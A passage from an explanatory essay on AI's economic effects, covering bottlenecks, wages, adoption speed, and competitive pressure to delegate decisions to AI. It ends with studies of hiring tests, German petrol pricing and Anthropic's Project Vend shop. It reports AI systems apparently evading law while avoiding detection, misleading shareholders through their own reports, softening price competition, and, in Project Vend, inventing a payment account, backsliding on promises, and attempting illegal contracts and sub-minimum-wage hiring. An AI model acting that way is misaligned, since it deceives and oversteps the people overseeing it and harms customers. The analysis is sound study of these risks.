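where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it becomes.

Once AI has taken over most of the calculations, the accountant spends 71% of the time on receipts. Making the calculations another ten times faster would raise output only from 3.6 to 4.8 times the original level. Halving the time spent on receipts instead would raise it to 5.6 times.

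All this assumes that people can move to the bottleneck. Suppose a firm has eight people preparing tax returns and two collecting receipts. If the eight can't collect receipts, perhaps because clients will only talk to someone they know, the firm completes no more returns than before, and about seven of the eight have nothing to do. If they can all collect receipts, output rises 3.6-fold, provided the firm finds 3.6 times as many clients. If the number of clients stays the same, the firm needs about three people instead of ten.

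AI can remove some bottlenecks. If banks and shops sent their records straight to an accountant's software, hardly anyone would have to chase receipts. If the work left to people takes as long as before, the whole job can get at most 5 times faster when AI speeds up 80% of it, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. But some bottlenecks don't depend on how capable the software is. The law may require a person's signature, and cells in a laboratory take time to grow.

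People who study the economic effects of AI disagree widely about how much such limits matter. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said that predictions of AI's peak effect range from adding 0.3 percentage points to annual growth to making the economy grow by more than 1,000% a year. Cotra said that people at the low end expect AI to keep growth in the richest economies at about 2% a year, because it has stayed there for the past 150 years through electricity, television and computers. People at the high end look further back, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year. Growth has sped up many times over since then, and they think it could do so again if AI and robots could build more AI and robots.

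Cotra leans towards faster growth. She said that a particular bottleneck, once examined, may be a reason to expect less than 1,000% growth, but not to expect only 2%, or even 10%. The accountant's example partly supports her, because a fivefold increase in output across a whole economy over ten years would mean growth of about 17% a year. But AI would have to speed up 80% of all work, including building, nursing and farming, and the tests above cover only work on a computer.

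### Jobs without good wages

People might keep working even if AI became better than them at everything, because they could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they would give up less than AI would by spending time on them. Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, presents the rise in AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index as a contest between AI's growing abilities and people's comparative advantage.

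Suppose that in an hour an AI system can review 100 contracts or hold 20 client meetings, while a person can review 2 contracts or hold 1 meeting. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to hold one meeting, it could review 5 contracts, while the person could review only 2 in the time they take to hold one. So if AI time is scarce, it makes sense to have the AI review contracts and the person meet clients.

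The person's pay depends on how scarce AI time is. If a contract review sells for $5, an hour of the AI's time is worth $500, and using it for meetings costs $25 per meeting, so the person can charge up to $25 an hour. If more chips bring the price of an hour of AI time down to $10, the AI can hold a meeting for 50 cents, and the person can't charge more than that. They still have a comparative advantage in meetings, but few people could live on that pay, and paying so little would be illegal in most rich countries.

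The same AI would make many things cheaper, which would make up for some of the loss. People could also do well if they owned shares in AI companies, or if clients would pay extra to meet a human. But comparative advantage by itself doesn't guarantee any particular wage.

### How quickly would firms change?

Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly. Researchers can invent a method in months, but companies then have to build products with it, and other people and organisations have to change how they work, which is usually the slowest stage.

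Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else as it was. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines, which required new buildings, new jobs and managers who knew how to run them.

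Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution wherever mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool that many American hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in development partly because its data included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was predicting sepsis in patients whose doctors already suspected it. Hospitals with such experiences will want a lot of evidence before they trust the next tool.

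The usual reply is that AI can spread much faster than electric motors did. A firm has to find and train every human bookkeeper it adds, but it can start a thousand copies of one good AI bookkeeper if there are enough chips to run them. AI can also do some of the adapting itself, such as writing the code that connects it to a company's old database. Epoch AI's experience with charts fits this view, since the organisation began to automate the task as soon as a model could do it. But Epoch AI is small and full of AI specialists, so a hospital or a tax office will probably take longer.

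Falling costs also make faster adoption more likely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Even the best models can get cheaper. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic charges considerably less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1.

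Costs matter because claim 4 is that AI will do most paid work "better or more cheaply". In July, AI often wasn't cheaper. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's costs at $150 per freelance project. If every attempt had reached the cap and clients had accepted 15.8% of the results, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a human freelancer. Someone would also have had to check about six results to find each acceptable one. If the cost fell 13-fold in a year and the success rate stayed the same, an accepted project would cost about $73, not counting the checking.

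But a lower price doesn't help with work that no model can do. Clients would still need a human designer for the bathroom plans, however cheap Fable 5's failed attempts became. Somebody would also still have to tell the cheaper copies where a firm keeps its contracts and which customer always pays late, or let them find out. On current evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that changing a whole organisation is slow, but a timetable based on the adoption of electricity may be too long for a task that a firm can hand over by changing a setting.

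### Freelancers, productivity and young workers

Freelance work is a good place to look for early effects, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell about 7% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

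Siddiq and Zhang also studied how clients chose freelancers. Education, past jobs and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. Perhaps clients care less about skill when AI can help a less experienced person do decent work. If so, AI can hold down an expert's pay even if it can't do the expert's job.

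OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, had more encouraging results. It found that demand was shifting between services, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both studies can be right, because clients may be spending more on AI projects and less on ordinary writing or translation. However, OpenAI has an interest in finding that AI creates work.

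National figures do not show productivity growth visibly speeding up. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before, which was at the low end of the range for the previous two years. But large gains in a small part of the economy could easily go unnoticed in this figure. Suppose some kind of work takes up 1% of all working hours, and AI lets people do the same amount of it 3.6 times faster, as in the accountant's example. Total output per hour would rise by only about 0.7%, and productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons.

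US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs had fallen by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally lay off each month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better than admitting to poor sales, while others may replace staff with AI without saying so. The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI. Goldman estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous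 trend, but many of those will end when the buildings are finished.

The clearest sign of trouble is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A firm can save on routine work by recruiting fewer beginners, which is easier than dismissing experienced staff. The pattern in France is similar but milder. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment in those occupations.

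Canada's figures are a reason for caution. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in November in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must have contributed to the decline there. Interest rates, for example, rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and companies often hire fewer people when borrowing is expensive.

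These figures are also too old to measure the effects of the best current systems. The data on Upwork contracts end in March 2026, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-5.5. At that time, the best agents still failed more than 95% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The productivity figure ends in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the official count of jobs for that month covers the pay period that includes the 12th, so employers had three days to react. The weak effects so far therefore don't show that Fable 5.2 will have little effect. It also can't have caused the shortage of jobs for young people, which began years earlier, when AI systems could do far less on their own.

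Experiments can give an answer sooner than national statistics. In early 2025, METR had software developers do some of the tasks on their to-do lists with AI and some without, and they were slower with AI. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she didn't expect this to remain true, and the models in that trial are now several generations old.

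## Why would firms that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that do not?

Claim 5 is that once AI makes some kind of decision better, faster or more cheaply than people do, competition will push firms to delegate it, even if their managers would rather not. Delegating means letting an AI system make a business decision, rather than asking it for advice or for help carrying the decision out. The claim could start to come true well before AI does most paid work. For example, a shop could let an AI system set its prices while people still stocked the shelves and served the customers.

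Suppose two online retailers sell the same 6,000 products and use the same AI. One lets the AI change prices by itself, while the other has a manager approve each price the AI suggests. If each approval takes a minute, repricing every product takes the second retailer 100 hours of work. To update its prices every day, it would need about 13 people who did nothing else, and some prices would still be hours out of date.

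If the approvals rarely improve a price, they only add to the second retailer's costs. It has to charge more or earn less, so it loses customers or investors. Its owners may then appoint a manager who will drop the approvals. If they don't, the retailer may shrink until its management has little effect on the market. Through this selection pressure, competition tends to enlarge firms with profitable practices and shrink or close the others, whatever their managers intend.

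### How the argument developed

Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, argued from the amount of machine work that people would have to manage. Suppose machines do the work of 7 trillion people in a world of 7 billion. Each person would have 1,000 machine workers to manage, and spending ten minutes a week on each would take 167 of the week's 168 hours. Christiano concluded that AIs left to themselves would outnumber and outperform those that humans managed closely.

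Christiano's example was PepsiCo. At present the company serves human interests because it consists of people who are legally bound to act for other people. If it managed itself, it could stay useful to society while pursuing goals that no human cares about. Christiano called this prediction more speculative than his other two, much faster economic growth and the replacement of human labour. He also thought regulation or other coordination was most likely to prevent this one, partly because people would give up less by preventing it.

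In 2023, Cotra's *What we're doing here* introduced Planned Obsolescence, a blog about a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions, which she calls the "obsolescence regime". In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a dilemma that could lead there. If people check everything that AI systems do, their work slows down, but if they don't, they give the systems the power to take over. She considers it crucial to find techniques that make AI's work trustworthy enough to avoid that choice. The dilemma is worst for companies that hope for recursive self-improvement, because one that stopped to check its AI's research could fall further behind every month.

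*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how firms could give up control without deciding to. In its fictional scenario, staff at first give an AI detailed instructions for producing advertisements and check its work. After a year of good results, they tell it to create a new campaign based on what worked before. Firms later give such systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Each step saves a little, and companies that refuse to take these steps lose to their competitors.

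Hendrycks adds that competition also selects among the AI systems. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so he expects it to do better. This advantage depends on enforcement. If breaking a law earns $1 million and the fine is $5 million, a firm gains on average if its chance of getting caught is 10%, but loses if it is 30%.

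Hendrycks worries about AI systems that deceive people and seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary business incentives would be enough for people to lose control, even if AI systems did neither. They expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they can't compete at all. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions, while AI brings few equivalent costs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for governments to reverse the trend.

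David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that once machines are better at important decisions, involving people will come to seem irresponsible. He compared it to hiring 12-year-olds, which employers don't want to do even for a dollar an hour. If he is right, comparative advantage won't necessarily keep people in work, because a firm may decide that a human isn't worth the trouble at any wage.

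### From a tenth of the market to half

How fast delegating firms would take over a market depends on how much faster they grow. If everyone else's share is the rest of the market, then after t years

delegating share ÷ rest = (starting share ÷ starting rest) × (1 + g)ᵗ,

where g is their yearly advantage in growth. Suppose they start with 10% of the market, so the ratio is 1 to 9. They reach half when the ratio is 1 to 1, which means that (1 + g)ᵗ has to reach 9.

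| Yearly growth advantage | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 221 | 442 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 20% | 12 | 24 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 10.8 |

Firms that delegate decisions to AI would take about five years to win half the market if they had a 50% advantage, but with a 5% advantage they would take so long that most of today's managers would retire first.

The advantage could grow as AI improves. If it started at 1% and doubled every year, delegating firms that began with 10% of the market would have only 13% after five years, but would pass half in the ninth year.

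Higher profits don't automatically bring much faster growth. Suppose that ordinary firms earn $10 a year on every $100 of assets, while delegating firms earn $15. If firms can expand only by reinvesting their profits, the two groups grow by 10% and 15% a year. Delegating firms therefore grow about 4.5% a year relative to ordinary firms (1.15 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.045), and they need 49 years to reach half the market even though they are 50% more profitable. Money from investors can shorten this time a lot. But in a city with a fixed number of taxi licences, a better-run taxi firm can't grow unless another firm sells its licences.

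Delegation can also spread without anyone going out of business, because firms copy each other. If firms with a fifth of the remaining market switched each year, delegating firms' share of the market would rise from 10% to 50% in under three years. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its head, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites this as a sign of where firms are heading. But those were job cuts, and a company can replace many of its staff while its managers still make the decisions.

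All these calculations assume that delegation gives firms an advantage in the first place, which requires four things:

- AI alone has to make better or cheaper decisions than a person working with AI.
- Delegation has to save a firm more than the firm pays for the AI's mistakes.
- The law must allow AI to make the decision.
- Rivals must be unable to agree to hold back.

### Is a person with an AI better than the AI alone?

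A firm that keeps human managers can still give them the same AI that its rivals use. They can follow its suggestions most of the time and overrule it when it is wrong. The average value of having a person review each decision is roughly

AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error.

Suppose a reviewer costs $15 per decision and catches half of the errors, and an error costs $1,000. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, each review saves $20 on average, more than it costs. If the error rate falls to 2%, the review saves only $10, so a firm that drops it gains $5 per decision. But if an error costs $100,000, the review saves $1,000 even at the lower error rate. So as AI improves, it becomes profitable to drop reviews of routine, low-stakes decisions long before reviews of high-stakes ones.

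This leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. A person who overrules the AI when it is right can cancel out the benefit of catching its errors, so a lot depends on how the two work together. Kahn (2025) describes a study of medical diagnosis in which the best results came when ChatGPT made a diagnosis and a doctor then gave a second opinion. ChatGPT alone came second, ahead of the reverse arrangement, in which the doctor went first.

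The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives a reason radiologists had trouble working with CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays. When two doctors disagree, they can discuss what one of them has overlooked, and may arrive at a diagnosis that neither had thought of. CheXpert couldn't discuss anything, so a doctor who disagreed with it could only accept or reject its answer. Language models can at least explain their answers, and a firm that learns to use them well may keep benefiting from human judgement for longer.

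Any advantage from keeping people involved in decisions may not last. Christiano expected people and machines to complement each other at first and then become substitutes, much as horses complemented carriages until engines replaced them. Better AI also makes human review harder to organise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), which found that motivating people to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Someone who reviews 50 decisions a day will see an error that occurs once in a thousand decisions about once every four weeks. An employer would struggle to tell whether that person was reading carefully or just approving everything.

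It can also take a long time to find out whether AI decides better. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the idea that AI has to fail under real conditions in order to learn from its failures. Developers have to wait for that experience to accumulate, and people may not want AI to practise on them. A large retailer can compare two ways of setting prices on thousands of sales in a day. But if an AI chose successful takeovers of other companies 60% of the time and human managers 50%, it would take roughly 150 to 200 of the AI's deals to be reasonably sure that it was better, and few companies make that many in decades.

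This difference also made mathematics easier for AI than laboratory science, and it suggests that firms will have good reasons to start by delegating frequent decisions with quick results. Pricing and stock control fit that description much better than strategy does.

### Who pays for the mistakes?

A firm compares the cost of having a person review an AI's decision with its own losses from errors, which may be much smaller than the total damage. Suppose an error does $10,000 of damage but the firm has to pay only $1,000 of it. If the AI makes errors in 2% of decisions and the reviewer catches half of them, each review prevents $100 of damage on average but saves the firm only $10. The firm will therefore drop a review that costs $15, and its rivals will have to do the same or accept higher costs. Firms that delegate can thus outcompete those that don't, even when delegation does more harm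 than good overall. If courts made firms pay for all the damage, the review would be profitable.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with, because a firm can profit for years before one happens. Suppose that delegating firms grow 5% faster than others, but 2% of them collapse each year because their AI makes a terrible decision. As a group, they still grow about 2.9% faster, since 1.05 × 0.98 is 1.029. At that rate, they go from 10% of the market to half in about 77 years, by which time about four in five of the original delegating firms have collapsed. If 5% collapsed each year, the group would slowly lose market share.

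Competition doesn't reliably keep individual firms from handing decisions to AI recklessly. In the first few years, a reckless firm that has been lucky looks just like a firm with an excellent AI, and its rivals may copy it. Insurers and lenders could slow this if they charged firms more for letting AI make dangerous decisions, but they would need to estimate the risk before they had seen many disasters.

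### Decisions that the law reserves for people

The law can remove the advantage of delegation by requiring a person to decide. Company law already does this to some extent. Delaware, for example, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a human being. *What will remain for people to do* argues more generally that there are "moral limits" to automation, meaning tasks with a moral character that people may not want to leave to machines, however capable the machines become. It also describes "preference limits", where customers prefer a human to provide the service. A bank could keep some customers by promising that a person would decide on their loans, even if its rivals were slightly cheaper.

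A legal duty applies to all the firms in a market, so none of them loses customers to a domestic rival by obeying it. That makes it much stronger than a manager's preference for keeping control. But it is weaker when firms face foreign competitors. If a country requires people to approve every change in a factory's production, the work may move to a country that doesn't.

Requiring a human to sign a decision is also different from requiring a human to make it. A loan officer who has to sign 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The officer could comply with the law by signing whatever the AI recommends, but the bank would in effect have delegated the decision to the AI. To prevent this, a law would have to set requirements that an inspector can check, such as a minimum time per case or a written reason for each decision. Those rules would bring back the costs that firms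 wanted to avoid, so Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that companies would lobby against them.

### Could firms agree to hold back?

Firms might keep delegating to AI or automating even if doing so harms all of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a mathematical model, first published in March 2026, to show why. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less money to spend, and that loss is spread over every firm that sells to workers. The model is about replacing workers, but firms could face the same problem when they hand management decisions to AI.

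The model is easiest to follow with numbers. These are illustrative:

- Ten identical firms each pay $100 for every job a person does, or $40 if AI does it, so automating a job saves $60.
- Some jobs are harder to automate than others. If a firm automates a share a of its jobs, adapting the work costs it an extra $50 × a² for every job in the firm.
- Workers spend 80% of their income on the ten firms' products, and they recover half of any lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Each automated job therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by 0.8 × 0.5 × $100, or $40.

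A firm that automates one more job loses only $4 of sales itself, and the other nine firms lose the remaining $36. It therefore keeps automating until the next job would cost $56 to adapt, which happens when it has automated 56% of its jobs. If the firms could decide together, they would count the full $40 and stop at 20%. The table shows how a firm's profit changes, per job, compared with a situation in which nobody automates:

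| This firm automates | The nine others automate | Change in this firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | +$2.00 |
| 56% | 20% | +$8.48 |
| 56% | 56% | −$4.48 |
| 20% | 56% | −$10.96 |
| Nothing | 56% | −$20.16 |

A firm earns more by automating 56% of its work, whatever the others do. When all of them do that, each is worse off than if none had automated anything. Foreseeing this doesn't stop them. Firms would break an agreement to stop at 20%, because any one of them could raise its gain from $2.00 to $8.48 by doing so. Competition makes the problem worse, since a monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and stop at 20%, while two firms would each go to 40%.

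Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that a universal basic income wouldn't change the result, because it would raise living standards without changing what a firm gains by automating another job. Taxes on profits from capital wouldn't change it either, but a tax on each automated job would. In the example, that tax would have to be $36, the loss that each firm imposes on the others, and firms would then stop at 20%.

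The result depends heavily on how much of their income workers spend on the firms' products. If workers spent 10% instead of 80%, each firm would automate 59.5% of its jobs, while the best level for the firms as a group would be 55%. The excess would cost the firms only about 10 cents per job, and every firm would be much better off than without automation. The trap is therefore more plausible for mass-market companies as a whole than for a single small industry. It also disappears if displaced workers quickly find equally good jobs.

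The ten firms in this model are identical, so they all automate to the same extent and keep the same market shares, and none outcompetes another. The model supports claim 5's point that a firm loses out if it holds back alone, but not its point that delegating firms will take over. In practice, an agreement to keep human decision-makers would be hard to monitor, because rivals can count a firm's staff more easily than they can tell whether its managers really made a decision. Competition law also forbids many agreements between rivals, so firms that wanted to restrain themselves might need a government to impose the limits.

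### If every firm delegates

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, published in the journal Strategy Science, presents another mathematical model, which starts where claim 5 ends, with every firm in a market letting an AI choose its strategy. Each AI picks a strategy from a very large set, predicts the results, observes what happens and updates its predictions. It learns only about the strategies it uses. The paper proves that the market eventually settles into a stable pattern called a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each AI predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and uses the strategy it predicts will do best. But its predictions about strategies it has never tried can still be badly wrong.

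The paper illustrates this with two firms that make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. The price is $100 minus the total number of units they produce. Each AI can choose among three levels of output:

| Each firm produces | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 units | $55 | $1,013 |
| 30 units | $40 | $900 |
| 45 units | $10 | $0 |

At first, each AI estimates that producing 22.5 units will earn it $837, more than either alternative, so it tries that. The price usually turns out to be $55, which is better than estimated, so it keeps producing 22.5 units. A firm that produced 30 units while the other stayed at 22.5 would earn $1,125, but neither AI tries this. The AIs never communicate, yet the firms end up as profitable as if they had secretly agreed to limit production, and customers pay $55 instead of $40.

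This result is a problem for claim 5 because the firms left after everyone has delegated may not be very competitive. A newcomer with a business model outside the AIs' catalogues could take customers from all of these firms. A manager at an existing firm could also add a new business model to the AI's catalogue, which would restart the learning. But the manager may prefer not to, because searching for a new model costs money, rivals may retaliate, and the market may settle into a price war afterwards. Firms with higher current profits have more to lose. In the paper's analysis, searching never pays if the manager thinks a price war is at least as likely as a return to the comfortable arrangement.

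In this model, AIs choose from a fixed catalogue that only people can extend. The paper assumes that people can sense when something is missing from their picture of a market and that current AI can't. It calls this its most controversial assumption and says the gap may be temporary. After the mathematics of 2026, it is hard to be confident that AI can't produce new ideas, although a new business model can't be checked the way a proof can. If AI systems could extend their own catalogues, the market might not stay in its comfortable state for long, and keeping a human strategist would give a firm less of an advantage.

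### Does better software take control from its owners?

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* argues that human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage, and therefore rare, and that the same could happen wherever people now use judgement. The page also gives the main objection, that people already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks and makes many "decisions", yet it hasn't generally taken power from them. For example, a navigation app chooses a better route than most drivers would, but the driver still chooses where to go.

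The objection is that owners can hand over decisions without losing control. A company's owners could let AI set prices, order stock and negotiate with suppliers, and still collect the profits and close the company if they wished, much as they already do with human managers. Claim 5 could therefore be entirely correct even if only the managers lost power.

However, owners can control a manager only if they can tell good management from bad. AI Impacts quotes an analogy by Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell from interviews or trial periods which of the many applicants are honest and which are just good at seeming so. Shareholders, similarly, may not notice for years that an AI is running their company towards some other goal, particularly if it also writes the reports they read. Past software is reassuring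 about tasks whose results the owner can easily judge, as when a driver notices that a navigation app has gone to the wrong town, but it is weak evidence about open-ended tasks such as running a company.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and no central office can collect it all. A firm's AI could have the same problem. A shop manager may know that one supplier usually delivers two days late and that an assistant is about to resign. If none of this is in the firm's records, an AI that orders stock will make mistakes that the manager wouldn't. Staff may also have good reason not to share what they know with a system that could replace them.

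This makes some decisions hard to delegate, but it doesn't necessarily favour people. Hayek argued for leaving decisions to whoever is on the spot, which could be an AI. If an AI answers the shop's calls and handles its deliveries, it will soon learn what "Tuesday" means. A firm with 500 shops could run a separate copy in each, and the copies could share what they learned more easily than 500 managers could. The knowledge the AI misses will mostly be the kind people pick up in person, such as the assistant's mood.

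Firms that want to keep relying on human judgement may also find it harder to hire people who have it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in training for work that they think AI will soon do. Shop managers, for example, usually learn from other managers over several years. If most chains stopped training managers because they expected to delegate the work to AI, a chain that still wanted experienced managers would have to train them all itself and would probably lose some to rivals. Its costs would rise even if AI were no better than people at running a shop.

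## What happens when businesses hand decisions to machines?

Economists measured the effects of delegating decisions to software in real firms before language models could run anything. The software did one narrow job, such as rating job applicants or setting the price of petrol, but enough workplaces used it to make the results informative. Since 2025, experiments have put language models in charge of whole businesses. These experiments are closer to what claim 5 describes, but they are few and mostly very small.

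### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. To find people who would stay longer, the firms introduced an online test of skills and personality. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted good performance in the past. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred.

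The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed in their jobs just over 25% longer. The test evidently improved hiring, but managers might have improved it further by making exceptions, for instance by hiring an applicant rated yellow who had impressed them in an interview.

Hoffman and colleagues counted each manager's exceptions as a share of the largest possible number. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has preferred a yellow applicant to two greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The managers' actual average was 22%.

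The more often managers overruled the hiring test, the sooner their hires left, even among managers at the same site with similar applicants. The researchers estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely overruled the test (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th).

Managers may have had to make some of these exceptions because every green applicant turned the job down, and the data didn't include job offers. But the pattern was the same where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. Green applicants who were passed over and then hired in a later month also stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Managers didn't seem to be giving up longer stays for faster work, since exceptions brought no measurable gain in output per hour.

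This is good evidence that a person with a machine's advice can do worse than the advice alone. It doesn't show that firms should remove the person, because every manager in the study could overrule the advice. The jobs were also unusually simple, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues cite other research in which human judgement added useful information about skilled professionals and scientific proposals.

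The advantage to a firm is modest. An illustrative call centre has 100 seats and a payroll of $3 million, and spends $2,000 to recruit and train each worker. If workers stay 100 days on average, it needs 365 recruits a year. If they stay 115 days, it needs about 317 and saves roughly $96,000, equal to about 3% of its payroll. Its rivals would notice this saving, but it would take a long time to drive them out of business.

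### Petrol stations that let software set the price

In Germany, many petrol stations went further and let software set their prices. Pricing programs that learn from rivals' prices, costs and past sales became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the gap between what they charge for petrol and what they pay for it.

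The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, as two of them explain in a summary (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if it changed abruptly on at least two of four measures within four weeks. The measures included how often it changed its price each day and how fast it reacted to competitors. About a fifth of stations qualified.

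Better-run stations might be more likely to buy the software and might also earn higher margins for other reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that its head office was encouraging adoption. Encouragement from head office has less to do with how well any one station is run.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations without a local competitor gained nothing. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

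The software more likely helped stations by weakening competition than by better judging what drivers would pay, since better judgment should also have helped stations without competitors. Suppose a station cuts its price by two cents to attract customers from across the road. If the other station takes a day to respond, the cut brings in a day of extra business. If it responds within minutes, the cut brings in almost no extra business and both stations earn less per litre, so neither has much reason to try it again. Consistent with this, once all the stations in a market had adopted the software, they were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

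Claim 5 holds only if a firm that delegates does better than a rival that doesn't. In these small markets, a station that adopted alone didn't earn a higher margin. Its margin rose when its rival delegated too, and drivers paid the difference. Firms may therefore be keen to delegate pricing even though it gives them no advantage over each other. Clark and Ershov caution that they have no direct evidence that any firm behaved anticompetitively, and can't tell whether neighbouring stations were using the same program.

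### An AI shopkeeper at Anthropic

A language model can do more of a manager's job than set prices. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

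Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI agent that lost money running a shop. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them at a loss.

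The agent handled discounts particularly badly. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. An item that cost the shop $2 and sold for $2.50 would bring in only $1.88 after that discount. When someone pointed out the problem, the agent agreed and said it would end the discounts, then started offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

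The second phase used newer Claude models, and by December 2025 the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the agent to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but they were realistic. The agent also got a customer database and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Part of the improvement may have come from the customers, who had begun to tire of pestering the agent for deals.

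Adding an AI boss helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic's explanation is that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. A firm that replaces human reviewers with another copy of its AI could have the same problem.

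Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law specifically bans. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Colleagues stepped in each time. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked the agent running their machine into giving away its entire stock.

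### A year of business in a simulation

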